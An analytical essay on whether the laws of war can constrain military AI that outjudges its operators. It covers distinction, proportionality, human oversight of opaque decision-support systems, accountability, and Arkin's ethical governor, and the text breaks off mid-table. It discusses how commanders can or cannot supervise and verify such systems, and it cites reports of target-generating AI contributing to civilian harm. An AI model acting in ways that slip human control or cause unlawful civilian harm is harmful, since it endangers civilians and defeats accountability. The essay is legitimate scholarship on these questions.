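# Whether the laws of war can constrain military AI that outthinks its operators, and how anyone could check

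## The rules of targeting, whom they address, and what a superhuman system would change

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, is the treaties and custom that govern how armed forces fight. It covers the treatment of prisoners and the wounded and the choice of weapons and targets, and it applies to every side in a war, whoever started it. The main written source on targets is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Its drafters wrote for human decision-makers, who read reports, give orders and can later tell a court what they knew.

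Armed forces now hand part of that work to software. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026, American forces used artificial intelligence (AI) to sift satellite and signals data and flag possible targets for commanders, according to Lyngaas's CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. Officers still understand, at least in outline, what such tools do. A system that judged targets better than its operators did, for reasons they could not fully follow, would pose a harder problem. Could the rules of 1977 still limit the attacks it planned or carried out, and could anyone check? Such systems are hypothetical, so the evidence has to come from partial cases: a constructed example, early designs, mathematical theory, experiments, one real strike, and disputes over contracts, regulations and treaty drafts.

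### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Distinction is the rule that armed forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Article 48 of the Protocol states the rule in general terms, Article 51 applies it to people, and Article 52 applies it to objects. An object counts as a military objective only if it both makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its destruction or capture would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

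An apartment block where only families live is a civilian object. If the army stores munitions in the basement, that use makes the building a military objective. Just Security's *Expert Q&A*, a primer by specialists on the targeting law of the Iran war, explains that the building regains its protection once the munitions are gone and nothing suggests they will return. A target list can therefore become outdated even if nobody changes it.

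The Protocol sets a default for doubtful cases. Article 50 treats a person of uncertain status as a civilian, and Article 52 presumes that a house, a school or a place of worship is not serving the enemy's military. *Defense Department Updates Its Law of War Manual*, a 2023 Department of Defense announcement, describes a comparable US legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. The Protocol gives no figure for how much doubt is enough. A human officer can apply the presumptions without one, but an engineer who sets the confidence level at which a program labels a vehicle hostile has to choose a number. That choice is a legal judgment, though the engineer may not notice making it.

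Proportionality, set out in Articles 51 and 57, prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. Suppose an air force expects a strike on a house to kill two civilians next door. The strike may be lawful if a senior enemy commander is inside, but those deaths are much harder to justify if the only target is a low-ranking fighter. The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that the law judges the attacker's decision on the information reasonably available beforehand. A strike can therefore be unlawful even if it kills nobody, or lawful even if it kills many people whose deaths nobody could have foreseen. Foreseeable indirect effects, such as a hospital losing power, also count.

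A programmer might write the proportionality rule as "refuse the attack if H > k × A", where H is expected civilian harm, A is anticipated military advantage and k is the most harm allowed per unit of advantage. Neither H nor A has an agreed unit, and no treaty sets k. The American manual, quoted in the Just Security primer, says the comparison is "often between unlike quantities and values" and leaves it to good-faith judgment.

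Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to comply with the other two rules. Article 57 requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and to give effective warning where circumstances permit. If several targets would yield a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least. For example, a commander who wants to cut power to an air-defence radar might bomb the power station, which also runs the town's water pumps, or hit only the equipment that feeds the radar. The law requires the smaller strike if it is feasible and achieves the military aim. If civilians then gather at the site and the expected harm becomes excessive, the attacker must stop the attack. Because the duty to verify covers whatever is feasible, an attacker with better sensors and analysis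 must do more to meet it.

By the usual count, 175 states have joined Protocol I, including China. The United States, Israel, Iran and India have not, though the United States and Iran signed it without ratifying it. All four are still bound by much the same targeting rules through customary international law, which is general practice that states accept as law and which binds even states outside a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2026) on the Iran war takes the common view that the Protocol's provisions generally reflect custom. The case that the proportionality rule is custom is strong. *Proportionality in Attack* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012), a chapter of the Red Cross study of customary law, gives the rule in nearly the treaty's own words and concludes that state practice establishes it for both civil wars and wars between states.

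Customary law is less settled on some points. The United States does not accept that custom includes the Protocol's general duty of "constant care" to spare civilians. American doctrine also treats some "war-sustaining" objects, such as oil facilities, as possible targets, but many states and scholars want a closer link to military action than the revenue an oil terminal earns. Two programs that each correctly applied their own government's reading of the law could produce different target lists for the same country.

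### Who owes these duties

Article 48 places the duty of distinction on "the Parties to the conflict", which in a war between countries means states. Article 57 places its main precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Its clause on stopping an attack says that an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive, but does not specify who must stop it or to whom this must be apparent. A paper from the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (2021) places precautions on those with both the authority and the practical ability to take them. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only to commanders at or above a given level, but the paper finds no reason for this limit in the Protocol's text.

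That answer works well for a pilot who can see the target and pull away. It works less well for a munition out of radio contact, whose sensors might detect a crowd of children without anyone who bears the duty knowing. Nobody can in practice intervene after launch, so the sensible reading is that the duty applies earlier, and whoever releases such a weapon must already have good grounds to think it will break off when it should.

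None of these provisions gives a machine a duty. A machine cannot join a treaty or be tried in court. The law treats it as an object, like a rifle or a map, and binds the people who use it. The Pentagon takes the same position. An official told Lyngaas that responsibility for lawful use rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the test in an investigation is whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system that helped produce it.

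Read literally, "those who plan" an attack could include a program that draws one up. Some military lawyers make a more modest argument from the same words. They say Article 57 prescribes an analysis but does not say that a human must perform it, so a commander may leave the analysis to a machine that does it at least as well. States disagree about this. Even if the lawyers are right, the machine acquires no duty and is only the commander's means of discharging one.

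*Warfare* (2026), a short encyclopedia entry on autonomous weapons, asks why anyone else should answer for the wrongs a machine commits of its own accord if it has something close to moral agency. The entry sets the question aside because only tools wielded by operators exist today. A better reason is that judging targets well and being a moral agent are different properties, and a system could far surpass its operators at judging targets without having any moral agency. However capable it became, the duties would stay with people, who would understand less and less of what they were answerable for.

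### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets while a person formally decides. People in the field often describe this range by the person's role. With a person "in the loop", the weapon fires only after that person acts. With a person "on the loop", it proceeds unless that person stops it. With people "out of the loop", no one has to act before the weapon fires, and no one can stop it.

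The definition of an autonomous weapon above follows the Pentagon's, and the Red Cross and many campaigners use something close to it. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the standard view and complain that it is very broad, covering landmines, missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radar. The expert group negotiating in Geneva settled on similar wording in 2026 for lethal systems, adding that the engagement results in loss of life. A British military document of 2017 used a narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand higher-level intent, and then stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood also examine a scholarly definition that requires a weapon to change its own internal states, and perhaps its own rules, in use. They object that nobody could properly test such a weapon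 before fielding it, so the definition would make every autonomous weapon illegal.

They overstate this, since plenty of ordinary software changes its internal state without becoming untestable. Still, the broad definition is better to work with, because it leaves governments less room to claim that their own weapons aren't autonomous. Public argument often misses that autonomy under this definition has nothing to do with intelligence. A landmine is autonomous but has no intelligence, while a program that plans an entire air campaign brilliantly but fires nothing is only decision support.

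The line between the two categories blurs in the field, partly because the same equipment can fall on either side. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission with an operator merely supervising. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each target. Design settings and procedure keep the drone out of the autonomous class, and its owner can change both. The Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how hard it is for outsiders to establish whether a weapon acted autonomously. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, which the manufacturer disputes.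 The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* argues more generally that many weapons already in service fit several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their operating mode.

Another question is what a person must choose to have "selected" a target. The Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected, and its examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks. The Just Security article on definitions poses a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The article finds no clear answer in the Pentagon's wording to whether the swarm may hunt for the tanks one by one across the area. If it may, the operator has in effect chosen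 a type of object and an area, and the machine chooses the individual targets.

The category of decision support also becomes less clear as humans give each decision less scrutiny. Lyngaas reports that Michael Kurilla, the retired general who oversaw the American bombing of Iran in 2025, said his command had built a system able to handle over a thousand targets every 24 hours. One person approving a thousand targets around the clock would have about 86 seconds for each. A large staff can share the work, so the figure does not show that anyone approved strikes without proper review, but it does show that the word "decides" can cover anything from a morning's study to a glance at a screen.

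Companies are also selling software that does more than rank. Scale AI, an American contractor, uses the term "agentic warfare" for AI systems that plan and carry out sequences of actions and offer commanders ready courses of action. It is unclear how the Pentagon's definitions would classify such a product. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon extend its autonomous weapons directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. That seems right, because if the best judgment in a headquarters comes from the planning software, a rule that covers only the systems that fire will miss most of what matters.

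### Faster, better informed, or wiser

A machine can outthink its operator in several ways, and people who worry about "superhuman" military AI tend to run them together.

Weapons first surpassed their operators in speed. The United States Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome engage incoming missiles and rockets faster than a person could. But they rely on simple calculations of where an object is going and how fast, so an officer with a recording could judge in an afternoon whether each engagement was right. Commanders manage such weapons by deciding in advance where and against what they may fire.

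Handling more information is a different advantage. Kurilla speaks of AI taking in tens or hundreds of thousands of data points and presenting them to a commander in coherent form. No staff could read all of that in time, though more people or a longer deadline would let them catch up. An analyst can still open any single item and can usually trace the few that were decisive. Corn's advice that commanders or their advisers must know where the intelligence comes from assumes that such tracing is possible.

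An officer given the same data and a month to study it would still reach worse conclusions than a system with better judgment, and could not wholly retrace how the system reached its own. "Superhuman system" should mean a system whose judgment on the matter in hand is better than its operators' and whose reasons they cannot fully follow. Both conditions are necessary. If a system judges better but its reasoning can be explained step by step, its operators can learn from it and check it. If it is opaque and judges no better than they do, it is a bad tool. But an opaque bad tool and a superhuman system look alike to the operator, because each sometimes recommends a strike the operator would not have chosen, or warns against one that looked fine, without giving a reason the operator can assess.

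As of late 2026, AI systems outperform human experts in several fields. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, in some cases with proofs that a separate program can check line by line, and they find security flaws in software faster than its maintainers can fix them. No armed force has disclosed a system that is superhuman at every part of targeting, and no public evidence suggests that one exists. According to Lyngaas, the technology is not ready to weigh how much civilian harm is acceptable, and experts say people should never hand that judgment over.

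AI may well surpass humans at some parts of targeting before others, because targeting mixes questions of fact with questions of value. Testers can score how often a system correctly tells a launcher from a tractor under a camouflage net. Investigators could also compare predicted deaths with counted deaths over many strikes, if they could reach the sites. There is no set of correct answers for scoring a system's judgment of whether those deaths were excessive. A developer could demonstrate superhuman skill at identifying launchers in roughly the way chess programs demonstrated theirs, but it is hard to see how anyone could demonstrate such skill at proportionality, except through agreement among the people whose judgment the system is supposed to exceed.

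### Binding, constraining and verifying

Arguments about law and military AI often stall because one person is asking whether a rule applies and another is asking whether it works. It helps to ask three separate questions about any proposed limit: whether it binds, meaning that it legally applies to somebody; whether it constrains, meaning that it changes what the system does; and whether others can verify that it has done so.

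Whether a law of war applies, whether it limits what a weapon does, and whether outsiders can check compliance are separate questions. Proportionality binds a state that launches an autonomous munition exactly as it binds one that drops an unguided bomb. But the rule will not constrain the munition in flight unless someone has turned it into design choices, settings or orders that affect the munition's behaviour. Limits that are not laws of war can also constrain a system, as when a supplier builds a model that will not perform some function. And a system might follow every rule without any outsider being able to tell.

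Compliance was hard to verify long before computers, because the law judges an attack by what the attacker expected beforehand, and outsiders mostly see the damage afterwards. Investigators can at least question witnesses, read messages and compare accounts when a human commander made the judgment. If a program produced the estimate instead, the closest equivalents are its inputs, its outputs and whatever records its owner chose to save, and states have military reasons to keep all of these secret. Even full access to a superhuman system might not be enough, since investigators would have as much trouble following its reasoning as its operators did.

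## A commander who cannot follow the machine's recommendation

A brigade fighting on the edge of a town uses a decision-support system that proposes targets. Over the past year, the system has identified what buildings are used for more accurately than the brigade's staff. It now recommends bombing a furniture workshop, which it labels an enemy command post, and predicts that the strike will kill two civilians in the house next door. The building looks like a workshop to the staff. They have drone footage of people and vans coming and going and some radio traffic from the district, but nothing that points to a headquarters. The engineers can list the data that went into the system, but nobody can reconstruct why it picked this building. If the system is right, the enemy officers will probably leave within two hours.

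This case is invented, as are the numbers given for it below. The commander has good reason to trust the system but no independent reason to bomb the workshop.

### The reasonable commander

Lawyers measure a decision like hers against what a "reasonable military commander" would have done. In 2000 a committee advising the prosecutor of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used the phrase in its review of NATO's bombing campaign. The committee thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian lives differently, and it chose a reasonable commander's judgment as the standard. When the tribunal later tried a general who had commanded the siege of Sarajevo, its judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive casualties. So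 a commander is judged on the information and time she had, but sincerity does not excuse a choice that no competent officer would have made.

Proportionality is the easier part of this case, although people tend to assume it is where an opaque machine causes trouble. If the workshop is a command post, the commander can weigh two deaths against it as she would with any other target, without understanding how the system works. The harder part is knowing whether it is a command post. If it is only a workshop, the strike has no military advantage and the dead will include the carpenters.

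Armies have long acted on sources they can't see inside. NATO intelligence staffs grade an informer's reliability from A to F and, separately, each report's credibility from 1 to 6, because a reliable informer can still pass on a false report. A year's record might earn the system an A, but tonight's unconfirmed report would probably get a 6, meaning that its truth can't be judged. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares people who work with opaque systems to dog handlers, who stay responsible for an animal whose workings they don't fully understand. The comparison is only partly apt, because a handler can usually dig where the dog signals explosives, while the commander can't inspect the cellar before bombing it.

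The duty of precaution requires the commander to take whatever other steps are feasible. Someone could send a second drone over the yard, check the dates on the system's inputs, or rerun the system without the oldest data to see whether the recommendation holds. She could choose a smaller bomb, or wait an hour in case the family next door leaves. An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE presents Israeli practice as a model and says commanders there must start from the underlying sensor data, the timestamps on images and the intercepted communications. It also says states should be able to explain every decision, but this commander could offer no better explanation than that the system is usually right.

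The political declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 requires commanders to "exercise appropriate care". *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets this as making conscious, context-specific decisions informed by the system's function, the commander's training and the law. The commander could do all of that and still not understand the machine's recommendation. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* points out that legal debate about verifying targets has concentrated on the operator's time, knowledge and biases, but none of these is the obstacle here. Time is short, and Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) insists that an army cannot excuse skipped precautions by citing a deadline it created itself, but in this case the enemy created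 the deadline.

### What her review adds

Suppose she has made every check and still thinks she should hold fire. Suppose also that, deciding alone, she is right in 90% of cases and the system in 98%, that each case has a yes-or-no answer, and that her mistakes have nothing to do with the system's. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

0.90 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.098 = 0.116

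In 1,000 cases, then, the commander and the system disagree 116 times. The system is right in 98 of those, or about 84%, and the commander is right in the other 18. She gets 900 cases right if she always follows her own view and 980 if she always defers. The system would also get 980 right without her, so if she always defers, her review only adds delay.

Real mistakes are seldom independent. If the staff and the system both rely on the same old map, they will be wrong about the same buildings. In the extreme case, where the commander errs every time the system does, they disagree only 80 times in 1,000, and the system is right in all 80. The answers they agree on are also less reliable. These are right 97.8% of the time, slightly below the system's own average, compared with 99.8% when errors are independent. If instead they never err together, they disagree 120 times and the system is right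 in 100 of them. Overriding the system every time is not sensible under any pattern of correlation, because in every 1,000 cases the system is right in 80 more of the disagreements than the commander, the same as its overall lead.

The commander's review is useful when she has information the system lacks. Suppose a liaison officer phones to report that displaced families moved into the workshop at noon, and the system has no access to his calls. Before the call, and leaving aside her own hunch, the odds were 49 to 1 that the recommendation was right. If such a call is sixty times more likely when a strike would be wrong than when it would be right, the odds become 49 to 60, and the recommendation is now more likely wrong than right. The system's good record doesn't change that, because it comes from evenings when nobody called.

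A commander's knowledge of an area can also help. Her 90% is an average, and it might include 400 cases in 1,000 where she knows the area so well that she is right 99.5% of the time. If she can tell which cases those are, and trusts herself in them and the system in the rest, together they score 98.6%, better than either alone. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, suggest treating good judgement as a finite resource, and these are the cases to use it on. They also argue that machines lack such judgement because nobody can codify it, and that if anyone could, engineers would already have built it in. This argument is weak for systems that learn from data, because nobody codified their other skills either.

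So far a wrongly bombed workshop and a wrongly spared headquarters have counted as equal mistakes, but the law forbids only the first. Suppose that half of 1,000 buildings are lawful targets and that the original error rates apply equally to both kinds of building.

| Rule | Correct decisions | Buildings wrongly struck | Lawful targets wrongly spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander decides alone | 900 | 50 | 50 |
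| System decides alone | 980 | 10 | 10 |
| Strike only if both say strike | 940 | 1 | 59 |

Under the last rule, her review saves nine buildings from wrongful attack but lowers overall accuracy. It leads to 49 more missed targets, some of which may go on to kill people. If she shares all the system's errors, she saves none of the nine buildings and still blocks 40 good strikes.

The mix of buildings matters even more. In a town, perhaps only 50 of the 1,000 are lawful targets. With the same error rates, the system recommends striking 49 of those 50 and also 19 of the other 950, so 28% of its strike recommendations are wrong, although it is right 98% of the time overall. When it recommends a strike and the commander would hold, she is right in about 78% of cases. The 84% figure combined disagreements in both directions. She needs the system's record on recommendations to strike, in towns,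 when her staff saw nothing. She also needs to know what the system was scored on, since, as Wood notes, it might find and hit vehicles very reliably without counting the civilians beside them.

### Whether the existing law already covers her

Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, began his reply to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report against "killer robots" with Seneca's remark that a sword is only a tool in the killer's hands. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, in a passage quoted in *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), say that it is not in itself unlawful for a machine to select and engage a target. *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman, 2014) sets out to fit the existing rules to such weapons. On this view, the law addresses the commander and treats the system like any other source, so she breaks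 the law if she relies on it unreasonably. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) adds that critics misread distinction, because a sincere misidentification after proper checks neither makes civilians the object of attack nor makes the attack indiscriminate by nature.

But a rule can apply to her without limiting what she approves. If trusting a system with a 98% record is always reasonable, she could read that record once and lawfully approve every recommendation for the rest of the war. Whoever chose the test cases would then set the real limit on the brigade's strikes.

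Other writers think the rules cannot work unless a person applies them. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Shany and Shereshevsky quote, holds that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) says in a position paper that distinction, proportionality and precautions depend on assessments specific to the context. The Asser Institute's *The influence of AI decision support systems on legal assessments* (2023) reports Taylor Woodcock's conclusion that decision-support systems cannot currently make the qualitative, value-laden judgements that proportionality requires.

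Woodcock's claim is about present systems, so a better one could overturn it, at least on the factual side, while Asaro's would hold however much the systems improved. The ICRC bases part of its case on opacity, arguing that if users cannot understand, predict or explain what an autonomous weapon will do, they don't control its effects, and it may be indiscriminate by nature. But a system can be predictable without being explainable. The brigade can predict roughly how often its system errs, though nobody can explain any individual recommendation. And a guided bomb aimed at the workshop will hit the workshop, whatever the reason for choosing it. The ICRC's argument is much stronger against a weapon that chooses its own target in flight, because nobody knows beforehand what it will hit.

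The strongest reply to Asaro is the military lawyers' reading of Article 57, under which a machine may do the analysis. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, concludes that weapons able to take all the required precautions would not violate the law, and puts great weight on rigorous review before use. This is persuasive for questions of fact. But no test can score a machine on whether two deaths are excessive, so the commander has no basis for deferring to it on that question. She may accept the system's identification of the workshop as a command post, but she should decide for herself whether destroying it justifies killing the family next door.

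The system might instead recommend destroying the workshop because it predicts, from a model of the campaign that nobody can follow, that this will shorten the battle by a week. Software that plans better than any staff may well produce such advice. Existing law is much stricter here than when the system calls the workshop a command post. The Protocol requires the object itself to contribute to military action, and it counts only "concrete and direct" advantage in the proportionality comparison. The commander could not say what the workshop contributed, so she would have to refuse, even if the prediction were probably true.

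### A duty to use the better system

Leaving an accurate system switched off could itself be unlawful. If the brigade's system would wrongly strike ten buildings where its commander would wrongly strike fifty, an attacker bound to do everything feasible to verify targets seems to have no excuse for ignoring it. Shany and Shereshevsky report that some scholars think the law could come to require autonomous weapons for this reason. The legal basis, according to the Red Cross's introduction to Holland Michel's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, is that commanders must assess all the information from available sources. Guided bombs are a rough precedent. On the usual view, no state has to buy them, but an attacker who already has them may have to use them in a crowded town if that would spare civilians and the mission allows it.

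Critics cite evidence from recent wars, which Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI* says is hard to reconcile with promises of better compliance. The paper cites reports that systems built to generate large numbers of targets contributed to strikes that increased civilian harm in Gaza. Nobody has shown that those systems judged better than their operators, so the reports don't refute the duty, but a state would have to prove that its own system does before relying on that duty. The reports also suggest that better accuracy alone may not reduce wrongful attacks, because an army with a faster system may strike more often. For example, 5,000 strikes with 2% of them wrong would produce 100 wrongful attacks, while 500 strikes with 10% wrong would produce 50.

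Even when a system is proven, a commander has a duty only to consult it, not to obey it. Precautions exist to protect civilians, so the duty is strongest when the system advises against a strike that the staff want. A commander who dismissed such a warning would struggle to justify her decision. When the system recommends a strike, Article 57 does not oblige her to carry it out.

In practice she may still feel obliged to defer. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* argues that AI will make some of the vaguer elements of targeting law more objective. If that happens, investigators may start to measure the reasonable commander against the system's output. Careful officers will then learn to defer, because on the first set of numbers an officer who overrides the system will be wrong 84% of the time, with a log as evidence, while one who defers and is wrong can point to the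 record.

### The freedom not to shoot

Shany and Shereshevsky grant, for the sake of argument, that autonomous weapons could obey the law better than soldiers do, but object to them anyway. The law of war allows soldiers to attack lawful targets but does not require it. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, was entitled to shoot an enemy soldier who ran along the top of a trench half dressed, holding up his trousers, but he held his fire. Shany and Shereshevsky care less about his pity than about the fact that he was free not to shoot, for any reason or none. They tie that choice to the human dignity of both the soldier and the target, who can hope to be spared as long as a person holds the weapon. An army of autonomous weapons might use all the force the law allows against every lawful target it finds.

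Their argument also shows a limit of the arithmetic, which assumed that every case had a right answer and that "right" meant a strike would be lawful. The commander may accept that the workshop is a lawful target and still spare it, perhaps because the two people next door are children, and accuracy figures don't cover that decision.

But the soldier's freedom may harm civilians. In the table, the commander alone wrongly strikes forty more buildings than the system alone, and the people inside them might well prefer an accurate attacker to one capable of mercy. Soldiers also use their discretion to act on anger and revenge. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic reduction in harm could outweigh their argument, and that a weapon built to hold back where the law permits firing would weaken it, though they see few signs that any state plans one. They end up placing the burden of proof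 on the state, which would have to show, most naturally in its weapons review, that the gain in compliance makes up for what people lose.

They do not think the objection applies to decision support. They argue that an officer who defers to a recommendation can still formally refuse it, and that courts hold soldiers responsible for choices made under other kinds of heavy pressure. This is their least convincing step. They valued the choice partly because it gives hope to the person under attack, and a commander who approves everything gives the people in the workshop no more hope than an autonomous weapon would.

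### Orders written in advance

A commander who cannot judge the recommendation in two hours might have exercised her judgement weeks earlier. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives that patients have written since the 1970s to record which treatments they would refuse once they could no longer decide. It would cover autonomous systems that act too fast, too slowly or too far away for anyone to supervise. A commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts, who would slow down fast simulated engagements and speed up slow ones until people could follow them. The directive would set out the authorised missions and their parameters, the commander's goals and how much risk she accepts, the split of responsibility between manufacturer and commander, and the records the system must keep.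 The system would then compare what it sensed with the scenarios in the directive and act only within them.

The brigade could, for example, forbid its target software from recommending a strike in a town if the recommendation rests on images more than six hours old or lacks two independent pieces of evidence a person can point to. The attraction of this idea is that a clerk could check both conditions without understanding the system. The recommendation to strike the workshop would fail the second condition, but so would recommendations to strike some command posts that the system had correctly identified.

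Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that medical care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and few people can foresee the decisions they will face. She answers that designers can restrict a machine to functions people can plan for, and that a machine, unlike a patient, cannot change its mind or depart from what it was authorised to do. That may hold for a smart torpedo, one of her examples, but for a superhuman system it assumes what needs to be proved. A care directive also counts for less if the patient was poorly informed. Devitt applies the same test to commanders, but no one can fully inform a commander about a system that no one fully understands. The commander is also accepting risks on behalf of nearby civilians, whereas a patient decides only about their own body.

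In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a similar proposal based on the military doctrine of "mission command", in which a superior states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and leaves subordinates to work out the method. They want people to command autonomous systems this way because close control gets harder as the machines take on more. But mission command depends on mutual trust and shared understanding. A colonel can let a captain improvise partly because she can ask him afterwards to explain his reasoning. When Hepworth and colleagues ask whether machines can meet the principles of mission command, they answer "Yes and No" for several of them.

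### Who answers for a wrong strike

Suppose the commander follows the recommendation, and the workshop was only a workshop. To convict her of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove a guilty mind. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the crime of disproportionate attack means intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, explains that courts typically require *dolus directus* of the second degree, meaning awareness that the result is practically certain, or at the least *dolus eventualis*, meaning the accused foresaw the risk and accepted it. The commander believed she was hitting a headquarters because of the machine's 98% record, so even the looser standard would be hard to meet. Across a thousand such decisions,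 she can be practically certain that some are wrong, but she never knows which, and a prosecutor has to prove what she knew about a particular attack.

Prosecuting anyone other than the commander would be no easier. The engineers meant to build a good system. Superiors are liable for crimes they should have prevented, but only if a subordinate committed one, and a machine can't commit a crime. Lawyers call this difficulty the accountability gap. It is narrower than the name suggests, since a commander who had taken the liaison officer's call and bombed anyway would bear serious responsibility.

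An officer who cannot understand the system's recommendation may still be blamed when it fails. Devitt (2022) argues that people deserve moral blame only if they knew the situation, could intervene and acted freely. Such an officer barely meets the first condition, but the public will want somebody to punish, and the officer is the nearest person. Devitt borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for a failure as the front of a car takes the impact of a crash, while those who built and bought the system are protected.

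A state cannot escape responsibility in the same way, because it answers for the conduct of its armed forces whatever any one officer intended. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, accepts that some military AI complicates individual responsibility and examines state responsibility instead. Yang adds that a state commits a wrong by fielding an autonomous weapon it has not adequately tested or reviewed. But a state is responsible only if it has broken a rule. If a reasonable commander would have expected a headquarters and two deaths, the state can argue that it broke none, and lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake over a target counts as a breach. The carpenters' families might then be unable to hold either an individual or the state legally responsible.

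In 2016 the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy she called "war torts". A tort is a wrong for which the wrongdoer owes damages even if it isn't a crime. Under her scheme a state would pay for serious violations of the law of war that its autonomous weapons caused, whether or not anyone had intended them. That would give states a reason to test their weapons more thoroughly, though a rich state might treat the damages as a routine expense. To help the carpenters' families, the scheme would also have to cover decision-support systems and reasonable mistakes, which is more than states have been willing to accept. Some states now offer condolence payments. The United States made many in Iraq and Afghanistan without admitting liability, and such a payment gives the family no right to learn how the building was chosen.

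## Arkin's ethical governor and later attempts to write the law into the machine

Damages and condolence payments reach the carpenters' families only after the strike. Some engineers have tried to prevent such strikes by building the law into the machine. The best-known attempt is by Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology. In 2006 he proposed a project to the US Army Research Office and won a three-year, $300,000 grant, according to *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. The grant paid for an opinion survey, a design and a prototype. Arkin described the design in a 2007 technical report and a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

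### A filter in front of the weapon

Arkin took the name "ethical governor" from the device James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within bounds. In Arkin's design, the robot's planner proposes an action, and the governor, a separate component between the planner and the weapon, can pass a lethal action, modify it or cancel it. The planner does not need to take the law into account. In the demonstrations, it tried to attack every enemy it had identified, so the governor had many attacks to stop.

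Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces Arkin's notation. Each thing the robot senses is a pair s = (p, λ), where p is a label such as "combatant" and λ is the robot's certainty about that label. If λ is below a threshold τ, the robot does not fire. Let ρ be the action the planner proposes, P_lethal the set of all lethal actions, and C the set of legal constraints. The lethal actions that satisfy C form the subset P_l-ethical, and the rest form P_l-unethical. The governor has to guarantee that

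∀ρ: ρ ∉ P_l-unethical

The robot never carries out an action from the unethical set. If a proposed action fails the governor's check, the governor replaces it with ∅, the null response, and the robot continues its mission without firing.

The set C contains prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions come from the law of war and from rules of engagement, which are a force's own orders about when to fire. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, for example an order to attack enemy convoys. Call the prohibitions F₁ to Fₘ and the obligations O₁ to Oₙ, each either true or false of the proposed strike. The governor permits the strike only if

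λ ≥ τ, and not (F₁ or … or Fₘ), and (O₁ or … or Oₙ)

The governor allows a strike only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) explain in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that legal permission alone is not enough, because a rule requiring the attack makes it easier to say who is responsible for it. The robot therefore lacks the freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky valued in soldiers, since it fires whenever these conditions are met unless its operator stops it.

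Every rule has a plain-language description and a logical form. The rule protecting cultural property, for instance, is written as "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", and the prohibition applies if both parts are true.

If a strike passes the rules, the program checks it for collateral damage. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that would break a prohibition, estimates the harm from the others and keeps the least harmful. If that harm is still more than a lookup table allows, the program tries a less effective weapon, and if it runs out of weapons it cancels the attack.

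| Military necessity of the target | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
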